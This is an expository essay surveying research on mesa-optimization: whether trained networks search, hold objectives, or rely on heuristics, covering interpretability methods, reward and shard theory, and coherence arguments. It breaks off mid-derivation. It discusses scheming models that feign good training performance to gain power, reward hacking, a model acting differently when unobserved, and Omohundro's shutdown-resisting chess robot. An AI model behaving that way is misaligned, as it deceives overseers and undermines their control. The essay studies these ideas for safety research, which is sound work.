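# How much goal-directed search do trained models actually contain?

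## Search, objectives and heuristics: what the question asks

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Engineers choose a measure of success and a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps until the network scores well. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, and it is hard to tell from the parameters what kind of program it is.

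Some researchers who study AI risk expect capable networks to search, which means generating several possible actions or plans, ranking them by an objective, and acting on the best. Others expect them to rely mostly on heuristics, which are rules that map features of the current situation to an output without comparing alternatives. On that view, a network has an enormous number of such rules and no single goal.

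A program that searches and one that runs on heuristics could do equally well in training, but they would probably fail in different ways. A system that searches can find a route to its goal that nobody foresaw, even in a situation unlike anything in its training. If the goal is slightly wrong, the system will pursue it just as competently. When heuristics are applied outside the situations they were trained on, some tend to misfire while others still work, and the errors have no common direction. Much of the worry that an advanced AI might work against its makers therefore depends on how much search training produces and what goals that search pursues.

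### Optimized and optimizing

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied most of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A system can therefore produce good results without being an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a designer considered possible caps and chose one that works, although the cap itself runs no optimization algorithm. The same is usually true of an image classifier, which training has optimized for low error but which does not optimize anything itself.

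A network could still be an optimizer. The training procedure is one by definition, because it searches over parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If it produces a network that runs its own search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is a proposed opposite of *meta*). The term classifies the whole network by the algorithm it runs and does not imply that the network contains a smaller agent.

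They then distinguish several things that people loosely call "the goal". The base objective is the loss or reward by which training selects a network. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer's own search uses. It can differ from the base objective because it is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training, not one that a programmer specified. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate skillfully to the furniture.

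A system's behavioral objective is the goal an observer would infer from what the system does, regardless of how it works inside. Every system has one in a trivial sense, and even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. We can't predict anything from an objective like that. The same problem arises more widely because we can find a utility function that fits any behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent one. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Two examples show why the doubt is serious. A thermostat, the example in the forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, represents a target temperature and acts on the difference between it and the present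 temperature, without ever considering an alternative. A route planner on a phone searches in the full sense, but its objective lasts only until someone types in another address.

So there are three questions here, and an answer to one does not carry over to the others:

- Does the network search?
- Does it represent an objective, in the sense of holding something that stands for an outcome and that its choices depend on?
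- Does that objective stay the same across situations?

A thermostat does not search, but it has an objective, which persists until somebody turns the dial. A route planner searches and has an objective, but that objective does not persist from one request to the next. The classic account of a dangerous mesa-optimizer requires search and a persistent objective.

### The parts of a search

A full search generates candidates, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predictions, and uses the scores to choose. Without several candidates, a network can at most look ahead, using representations of future steps to choose the present one, possibly along only a single line of play. A network that computes scores but doesn't use them to choose is not searching either. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, a researcher describes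 a working hypothesis that the network contains candidate plans, each with an evaluation attached. The researcher also says that methods for telling whether a given model is goal-directed are "not there yet".

One can point to the lines of code that do each job in a handwritten program but not in a learned one, where it is not even obvious what to look for. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, note that most people accept standard game-tree and route-finding algorithms as search but disagree about whether natural selection and the training procedure itself count. An image classifier narrows many possible pictures to one label, and nobody means that by search, so narrowing down possibilities cannot be the test. People also search without listing complete solutions. A strong chess player sees groups of pieces as single units and looks for threats, each of which rules out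 many plans at once. If a network worked this way, its candidates would not be moves, and a researcher who looked only for moves would miss them. NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a target that one can swap while the rest of the system keeps working, because a general-purpose search has to take its target as an input.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another forum post, argues that the 2019 definition also errs in the other direction, by being too loose. Read literally, it might cover an attention layer, a standard component of language models that scans many pieces of input and reweighs them. The post predicts that real networks will contain "a messy stack of heuristics" with search-like abilities mixed in, and that there will be no point at which a model switches from not optimizing to fully optimizing. It compares such a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who has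 no time to calculate and relies on patterns learned through years of slow calculation. The grandmaster's move approximates what a search would have found, even though no search took place.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* states the heuristics view more strongly. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that the network has learned from data, such as a lookup or a bit of arithmetic, and proposes that networks generalize by combining heuristics in new ways. The post accepts that language models may search or plan, and suggests that heuristics could together carry out the search. That seems right. Any search in a network has to consist of simple operations, so finding simple operations does not refute it. The remaining dispute is whether these operations together generate candidates, predict outcomes, score them and choose one, and over how wide a range of situations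 they do so.

### Three agents in a maze

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid, and a flag marks the goal in the top-right corner. The grid, starting position and flag stay the same throughout training. Any agent that reaches the flag in six moves earns full reward, and three very different programs can do this.

Three programs move through the same grid maze to a flag. One is a lookup table, which stores one move for each square along the route. Another follows a rule: go right if the square to the right is open, otherwise go up. The last is a planner, which has a map of the grid, traces possible routes on it, counts their steps, and takes the shortest, going right whenever two routes tie. All three go right three times and then up three times, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them in this maze.

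| Change to the maze | Lookup table | "Right, then up" rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the flag | Reaches the flag | Reaches the flag |
| Wall on the third square of the bottom row | Stuck at the wall | Reaches the flag | Reaches the flag by the same moves as the rule |
| Wall on the third square up in the right-hand column | Stuck at the wall | Stuck at the wall | Reaches the flag by turning up one column earlier |
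| Flag in the top-left corner instead | Goes to the top-right corner | Goes to the top-right corner | Reaches the flag |

The wall in the bottom row shows that the lookup table isn't planning, but the rule gets around the wall in six moves, just as the planner does. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the rule plans. A wall in the right-hand column is needed to tell the rule from the planner. In a network with thousands of rules, we should expect many to pass a test like this by luck.

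Moving the flag tests a planner's objective, while the wall tests examine its search. A second planner whose objective was to reach the top-right corner, rather than the flag, would pass both wall tests. When the flag moved, it would still walk efficiently to the corner, which would now be empty. Its search would work perfectly, but its objective would be wrong, as with the red doors.

A test is evidence of search only to the extent that training could not have covered it, so even unfamiliar mazes do not fully settle whether a model searches. Fourteen squares of this grid are neither start nor flag, so there are at most 16,384 ways to place walls on them, and a large enough table could store a route for each. That table would pass every wall test, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a purely tabular model is never a mesa-optimizer.

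Behavior in new mazes can also suggest a method between storing values and searching a map. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment that tested people and rats on 25 layouts of a ten-by-ten maze with various sections closed, and compared them with three simulated learners. The first stored the value of each move and needed many trials to revise it. The second searched a map and adapted quickly. The third, an intermediate learner, stored which squares tend to follow which. Both species behaved most like the intermediate learner, then the map-searcher, and least like the learner that stored values.

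In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the wall test on real networks, which they trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections, but their route planning broke down when detours forced them off that route. The researchers also reconstructed street maps from the networks' outputs and found streets with impossible orientations. They concluded that the networks were far from recovering the true map.

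Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the inside of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. At one layer, they could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also found a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination that favors moves leading that way. The failures came from interference. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the taxi's current position weakens, and overlapping signals for other intersections produce illegal turns. So a failed detour test does not show that the map is missing. The compass also illustrates why the three questions need separate answers. It looks like a represented objective, different for each ride, that guides the choice of moves without any evident comparison of routes.

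Objectives are just as hard to infer from behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text grids to a goal. In grids with a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Getting the key may have become a minor goal, or the model may habitually treat keys as important. Its moves are consistent with both explanations. Arghal and colleagues add that a system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, so failure is weak evidence about whether it has the goal.

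Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that walks to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always divide the possibilities more finely. They also doubt that examining a system's internals helps, because different internals can realize the same goal. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the trained weights guessed the task no better than chance. Their point that goals can always be divided more finely holds for any system less tidy than the planner. The experiment is weaker evidence, because the raw weights of such small networks are very different from the activity of a running network, where Beckmann and colleagues did recover the direction of the destination.

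### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. Most of the evidence about what happens during a forward pass comes from four tools.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from the activations, such as the position of the flag. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also warn that a powerful enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. A probe can also detect something correlated with the intended fact instead of the fact itself. In an example from NicholasKees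 and janus, a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might be reading the number of pieces on the board.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one word with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the inserted activation carried enough information to cause the shift. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

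*Ablation* means removing or zeroing a component to see what stops working. If a behavior disappears, the component was necessary for it under the conditions of the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that this may not hold on other inputs, where another component might compensate. Removal can also be incomplete, since *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that erasing a single direction in the activations can leave the information in place in another form.

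*Steering* adds a vector to the activations to push behavior in a chosen direction. When Beckmann and colleagues used steering to fix their compass to a direction, the taxi followed that direction over the next twelve moves, with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they ablated the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. These results are much stronger evidence that the network uses the compass than a probe alone would be.

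Activations can predict a behaviour without causing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. Suppose the activations at one layer predict refusals very well. Something earlier in the network, such as a representation of the topic, might produce both those activations and the refusals, with the layer itself playing no part. If a researcher changes only that layer and the refusals change, that explanation fails. However, the intervention shows an effect only on the prompts the researcher tried. It does not show that the layer is the whole mechanism or that the effect will hold for new prompts.

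Suppose the three maze agents were networks that each received a picture of the grid. A probe might find the flag's position in all three, because the flag is in the picture and a network need not discard it. If a researcher patched in the flag's position from another maze, only the planner would change its route, which would be evidence that it uses an objective. To get evidence of search, the researcher would also have to locate the candidate routes and their scores, raise the score of a bad route, and see whether the agent takes it. Finding no candidates would be hard to interpret because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, it would rule out only candidates in a format the tool could detect.

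## Arguments about what training selects for

Researchers have examined the internals of only a few networks this closely, and they cannot yet examine those of future systems. Predictions about them therefore rest on arguments about which programs would score well in training and which of those a long series of small parameter changes could reach.

### The case for search

Hubinger and colleagues measure the work it takes to find good behavior in terms of bits. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning the network's behavior directly, or the network can supply them while it runs by working out what to do in each case.

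A network that searches needs to find a good action only for the current case, whereas training has to find heuristics that work in every case. Search can also adapt to a new situation immediately, while heuristics stay fixed until the network is retrained. How much this matters depends on the task. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing. Chess and Go have far more positions than anyone could prepare for, and the best programs for them in 2019 combined a handwritten tree search with learned heuristics.

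Hubinger and colleagues put this into a toy model. Suppose a task has N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has a budget of P bits. Let x be the number of bits that the network's own search contributes to each instance, and f(x) the number that training must spend to produce a search that good. Training spends the rest on tuning, which it has to split among the N instances. The best choice of x is the one that maximizes

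$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The second term isn't divided by N because the network can apply its whole search to whichever instance comes up. Another bit of search is therefore worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training.

For example, suppose the budget is 1,000 bits and a search worth x bits uses 10x² of them. A search worth 10 bits then uses the whole budget.

| Instances (N) | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
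|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search makes almost no difference with ten instances, but with a thousand, a network that searches gets ten bits per instance, compared with one bit for a network without search.

Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most important is probably that every instance needs its own policy. A heuristic like "move toward the flag" helps in most mazes, so ten thousand mazes might count as only a few dozen instances in the formula. Diversity favors search only to the extent that the right answers in different cases have little in common.

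According to the compression argument, training could produce a search procedure even without diverse tasks. Training tends to favor simple solutions, partly because networks are more likely to fit simple functions even when nothing penalizes complexity. A list of the turns through one very long maze takes a lot of space, but a routine that finds a path through any maze can be short. Strong enough pressure toward short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver in a network trained on only one maze.

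The compression argument is a good reason to expect something more general than memorized answers, but the shortest program that works may not be a search. For example, keeping one hand on the wall will get anyone through a maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, and that rule is shorter than a route planner. Whether the general solution is a search depends on whether the task has a shortcut like this, and many tasks do.

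Training on human behavior may also select for goal-directed search. People plan, so a network that predicts what they do may need a way to work out which actions serve a goal, and it could use the same process to choose its own outputs. This argument applies more to language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote, than to a network trained only to play chess.

### Storing the answers instead

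Hubinger and colleagues also list reasons why training might not produce search. Training changes a network in small steps, and each step has to improve the score, at least approximately. Part of a search algorithm may be useless until the rest is there, in which case no series of such steps leads to the full algorithm. Some parts are useful by themselves, though, which may make this less of an obstacle. A component that scores positions is already a heuristic for choosing moves, and one that predicts the next position helps with many tasks.

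Pressure to answer quickly is a more serious obstacle to search, because it favors doing the work during training and storing the result. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that many models would probably be networks of highly tuned heuristics, since training them used vastly more computation than running them. Such a network would do little search, like a chess grandmaster with one second to move. Memory for intermediate results favors search, because it lets a network continue a computation over many steps. A language model that can write out its reasoning therefore has more room to search than one that must answer in a single forward pass. If engineers build search into the system, the network gains less from learning its own.

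A model's depth puts a hard limit on how many sequential steps fit in a forward pass. An agent with four moves available at each step that looks ten steps ahead has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of moves to consider. Checking them one at a time would take about a million evaluations. A large language model has on the order of a hundred layers, and it needs some of them to interpret its input.

The objection is strong against that program but weaker against search in general. Each layer of a network does many computations in parallel, so a network that extended every sequence at once could build the tree in ten steps and pass the scores back up in ten more, although it would need room for a million positions. It could also keep only the five most promising positions at each step, which would reduce the search to about 180 evaluations. In a four-by-four maze, the million sequences visit at most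 sixteen squares, so a network could label each square with its distance from the flag and then move to the neighboring square with the lowest number. We should therefore expect any search inside a forward pass to be shallow, narrow, or built around some regularity of the task, which is also the kind of search a researcher would find hardest to recognize.

A limit like this caps x in the formula. If the network had a thousand instances and time for only 2 bits of search, it would still do better with search than without, but its total would be about 3 bits rather than 10.

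### World models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that capable agents must have a model of their world. This would seem to support the case for search, because a planner needs such a model. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

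The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing any one of several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or whether it is rational.

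The proof shows how to extract the model without looking inside the agent, by giving it goals and observing its choices alone. Suppose we want to estimate how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can step left first, and then the door must open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or it can step right first, and then the door must open on more than k. A competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed, so it steps right when k is 20 and left when k is 90. If it switches at around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

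For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With p = 0.7, a failure rate of 10% and goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.007. An agent that is good only at goals it can achieve in one step doesn't need a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even a partial one from its choices.

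They also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. The version for random agents requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also showed that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

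Richens and colleagues say the theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A planner could work out the best action for every goal and every state and write the answers in an enormous table. An agent that only looked up its actions in that table would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the door's 70% from its choices, but it would never compare two actions. "Contains a world model" here means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices.

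The theorem is more interesting when combined with the compression argument. The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, so no real network could store a table covering them all. A network that handled deep goals in general would have to compute its answers from something compact, and a world model with a planner is an obvious candidate. There may be others, which the theorem does not rule out. The theorem also does not show whether the agent has a persistent objective, since every goal in it comes from outside the agent.

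### Reward and what it reinforces

The remaining arguments are about objectives. Many of them concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. This process does not by itself show that the system will end up with reward as its goal.

Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In most RL algorithms, reward is used only to update the parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If none of those computations involved reward, there is no desire for reward to strengthen. Turner gives the example, repeated in Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), of a robot that earns reward for picking up trash. The robot might learn to run a particular grabbing routine when its trash detector fires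 near the center of its view. Following that rule earns plenty of reward, though the rule doesn't represent reward or even a clean room.

Quintin Pope and Turner built a broader account on this idea in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts because it led to reward in similar ones before. On this account, a trained agent has many shards, which can reinforce or oppose one another, and what it pursues depends on which shards the situation activates.

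Shard theory is compatible with networks that plan, though people sometimes read it as denying that they do. A shard could use planning machinery, so an agent might search competently for a way to get trash into the bin in one room and for a charging socket in the next. Shard theory mainly casts doubt on whether the objective stays the same across situations, which is the last of the three questions.

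Turner's argument is right about what reward does, but it doesn't establish that training will never produce a system that pursues reward. If a model sometimes thinks about how its work will be graded, and scores higher when it does, RL will strengthen that habit. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes pursuing reward from reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A boat in a racing game that learned to drive in circles for points was hacking its reward, although it had no concept of reward. A coding model might instead pursue reward without hacking it, leaving the tests alone because it expects a grader to catch any cheating. It behaves as intended, but the same reasoning could lead it to behave differently when no grader is present.

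### Counting possible goals

Some researchers try to predict a network's objective by asking how many objectives are compatible with good training scores. Hubinger and colleagues took an early version of this approach. In one of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent whose objective is light behaves identically to one whose objective is button presses, so training, which selects on behavior, doesn't distinguish between them. They concluded that most mesa-optimizers with good training scores would have a wrong objective, because many wrong objectives would do as well in training as the right one.

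Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to deliberate deception in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is a model that performs well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. Almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a sufficiently informed model a reason to do this, while a model that performs well for more innocent reasons needs a goal fairly close to what training rewards. So there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers, and without other information we should take seriously the possibility that training produces one. Carlsmith did not treat every goal as equally likely, and he called the version of the argument he found most persuasive "hazy". He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25%, assuming developers use fairly standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

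Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has fitted its training images and must now give yes-or-no labels to 1,000 new ones. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings are consistent with the training data, but only one is entirely correct. If every labeling were equally likely, the network would label about half the images correctly. Real networks do far better, so counting the possibilities is a bad guide to what training produces. Belrose and Pope also objected that the result of the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and that it is a mistake to picture a goal as a separate part that training inserts into a network.

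Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that they should have counted parameter settings, or programs, rather than the input-output functions that these produce. Simple functions correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated ones, so this count predicts that networks will generalize. The argument for scheming would then be that schemers take up more of the space of well-performing networks than non-schemers do.

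That answers the comparison with image labels, but it also removes most of the argument's apparent simplicity. Listing many possible goals is now weak evidence, because a single simple goal might take up more of the parameter space than a million complicated ones, and nobody knows how to measure those volumes for goals in a large network. Counting still has some use as a warning that good training scores don't determine the objective, but it seems a very weak basis for assigning probabilities. It also can't show whether a network has an objective at all, since it counts only networks that have one.

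### Measuring the pressures

Measuring what training strengthens would be better than counting what it might find. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the chance that a pattern of thought ends up controlling the model's behavior depends on how well training rewards it and how likely it was before training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses on the starting point, including "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which an early lead grows.

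In its simplest form, the Price equation from biology gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader and receive an average reward of 0.8, while the other half receive 0.6. If each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mentions the grader rises from 50% to about 57% in one round, whether or not mentioning the grader caused the higher reward.

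*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers added an irrelevant trait that correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with, which matches Turner's point.

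Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers tested the framework in several training setups.

Varied training may be one such pressure. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Variety might help any strategy that works across environments. If a model makes 10,000 training attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced on all 10,000. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced on only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced on all 10,000. This is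 the same division by N as in the 2019 formula, except that it favors whatever carries over between environments, which may or may not involve search.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* divides attempts into those that reason about reward and those that do not. It assumes that either approach can eventually reach a perfect score, that each improves with use, and that progress in one does not improve the other. Training on varied environments then favors reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives better average results at the start and transfers between environments at least as well as the skills used in the other attempts. Given enough environments, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can become dominant. The post describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

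Both conditions could easily fail. Thinking about the grader might add nothing for a model that already knows how to do the task, and it takes effort that could have gone into the task itself. Other skills carry over just as well, such as arithmetic, which a commenter on *Physics of RL* gives as an example, or careful reading of instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several related motives that training would favor about equally. Varied training is therefore a better reason to expect general strategies than to expect reward-seeking in particular. Apollo Research and OpenAI did measure growing reward-seeking in OpenAI's model o3 during RL, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

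## Coherence arguments: must a capable agent have a goal?

Predictions based on training depend on details such as how varied the tasks are or whether a network represents its grader. Coherence arguments try not to rely on these details. They start from the claim that an agent whose choices conflict with one another will waste things it values. If capable agents avoid such waste, their choices should fit together as though each agent were pursuing one goal, regardless of the process that produced the agent.

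### The utility theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes for choices to fit together in this way. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give each of several outcomes some probability. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists four conditions, or axioms:

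- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then the agent prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then the agent also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y when, in both cases, it gets Z otherwise.

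An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number u, called a utility, to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

$$EU(X) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that lottery X gives to outcome xᵢ. An agent is coherent if one such function fits all its choices.

We can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose it prefers a week in Paris to a week in Rome, and Rome to staying at home. We can give Paris a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. Then we offer the agent a choice between Rome for certain and a gamble that gives it Paris with probability p and home otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when p is 0.7, Rome has a utility of 0.7. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding a million to each would leave all the choices the same.

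### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't imply that there is anything wrong with violating the axioms. Showing that there is requires a separate argument, usually one in which somebody offers the agent a series of trades.

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for B, $1 to swap B for C, and $1 to swap C for A. It now holds A again but has $3 less, and because its preferences haven't changed, it will make the same trades again if they are offered. This is called a money pump. The agent's strategy is *dominated*, which means that another available strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, that other strategy is to refuse every trade.

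A money pump can drain an agent with circular preferences even if no one is trying to exploit it. In a 2007 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It would drive in circles, burning gasoline with no benefit to itself.

The pump for independence is harder to see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), builds one from the Allais paradox, a famous finding about human choices. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, these preferences require

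$$u(\$1\text{M}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{M}) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45\,u(\$5\text{M}) > 0.5\,u(\$1\text{M})$$

Doubling both sides of the inequality on the right gives 0.9u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the one on the left.

To exploit this, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, one for the certain million and one for the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million, and someone is about to flip a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, the choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. The player prefers the second and pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back. If the coin lands heads, the player has lost a cent. In both cases, the player would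 have had more money by leaving the switch alone.

### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) applies these ideas to AI and predicts that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change. In markets and natural selection, inconsistent preferences are a disadvantage only when competitors currently exploit them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that a system that could examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove those that didn't take too many resources to fix. In the limit, it would behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

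Omohundro's example of the danger is a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. It can't win games while switched off, so it would resist being switched off. More computers and energy would help it win, so it would try to get them.

This argument assumes that the system has a goal before any coherence pressure begins. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal through its actions, so the argument is about how such a system would organize its goals and does not apply to a network of heuristics without any goals. An exploitable system also won't necessarily change to prevent exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer.

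Yudkowsky makes a claim about how a capable AI would look from outside. One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the liver and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives for less money. Once he has removed all such mistakes, some price per life will be consistent with his choices, at least if each option is small compared with his budget. Robert may never think of that price, because he could get there by adjusting his spending until he sees no way to save more people.

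Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But we may not be able to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more capable than we are, so it would look coherent to us. In that case, the utility function is our description of the machine's choices. Researchers have also fitted utility functions to language models' choices, and nothing inside a model has to correspond to those either.

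### A utility function for any behavior

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that such a description is always available. Take any agent and write down its policy for every possible history. Then define the utility of a complete history h as

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the policy would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent always gets the maximum utility of 1, so it maximizes expected utility no matter how it behaves.

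This works even for the agent that lost $3. Its constructed utility function assigns 1 to histories in which it accepts all three trades, as it did. The function doesn't mention money, so losing $3 doesn't lower the agent's utility. An agent that refused all three trades would be just as optimal under a function constructed from its own policy. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. We can't write down such a function until we know what the agent would do, so we can't use it to predict the agent's behavior.

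The theorem does rule out some behavior if we restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on which item the agent holds and how much money it has, and not on how it got there. If the agent starts with m dollars and strictly prefers to make each trade, then

$$u(A, m) < u(B, m-1) < u(C, m-2) < u(A, m-3)$$

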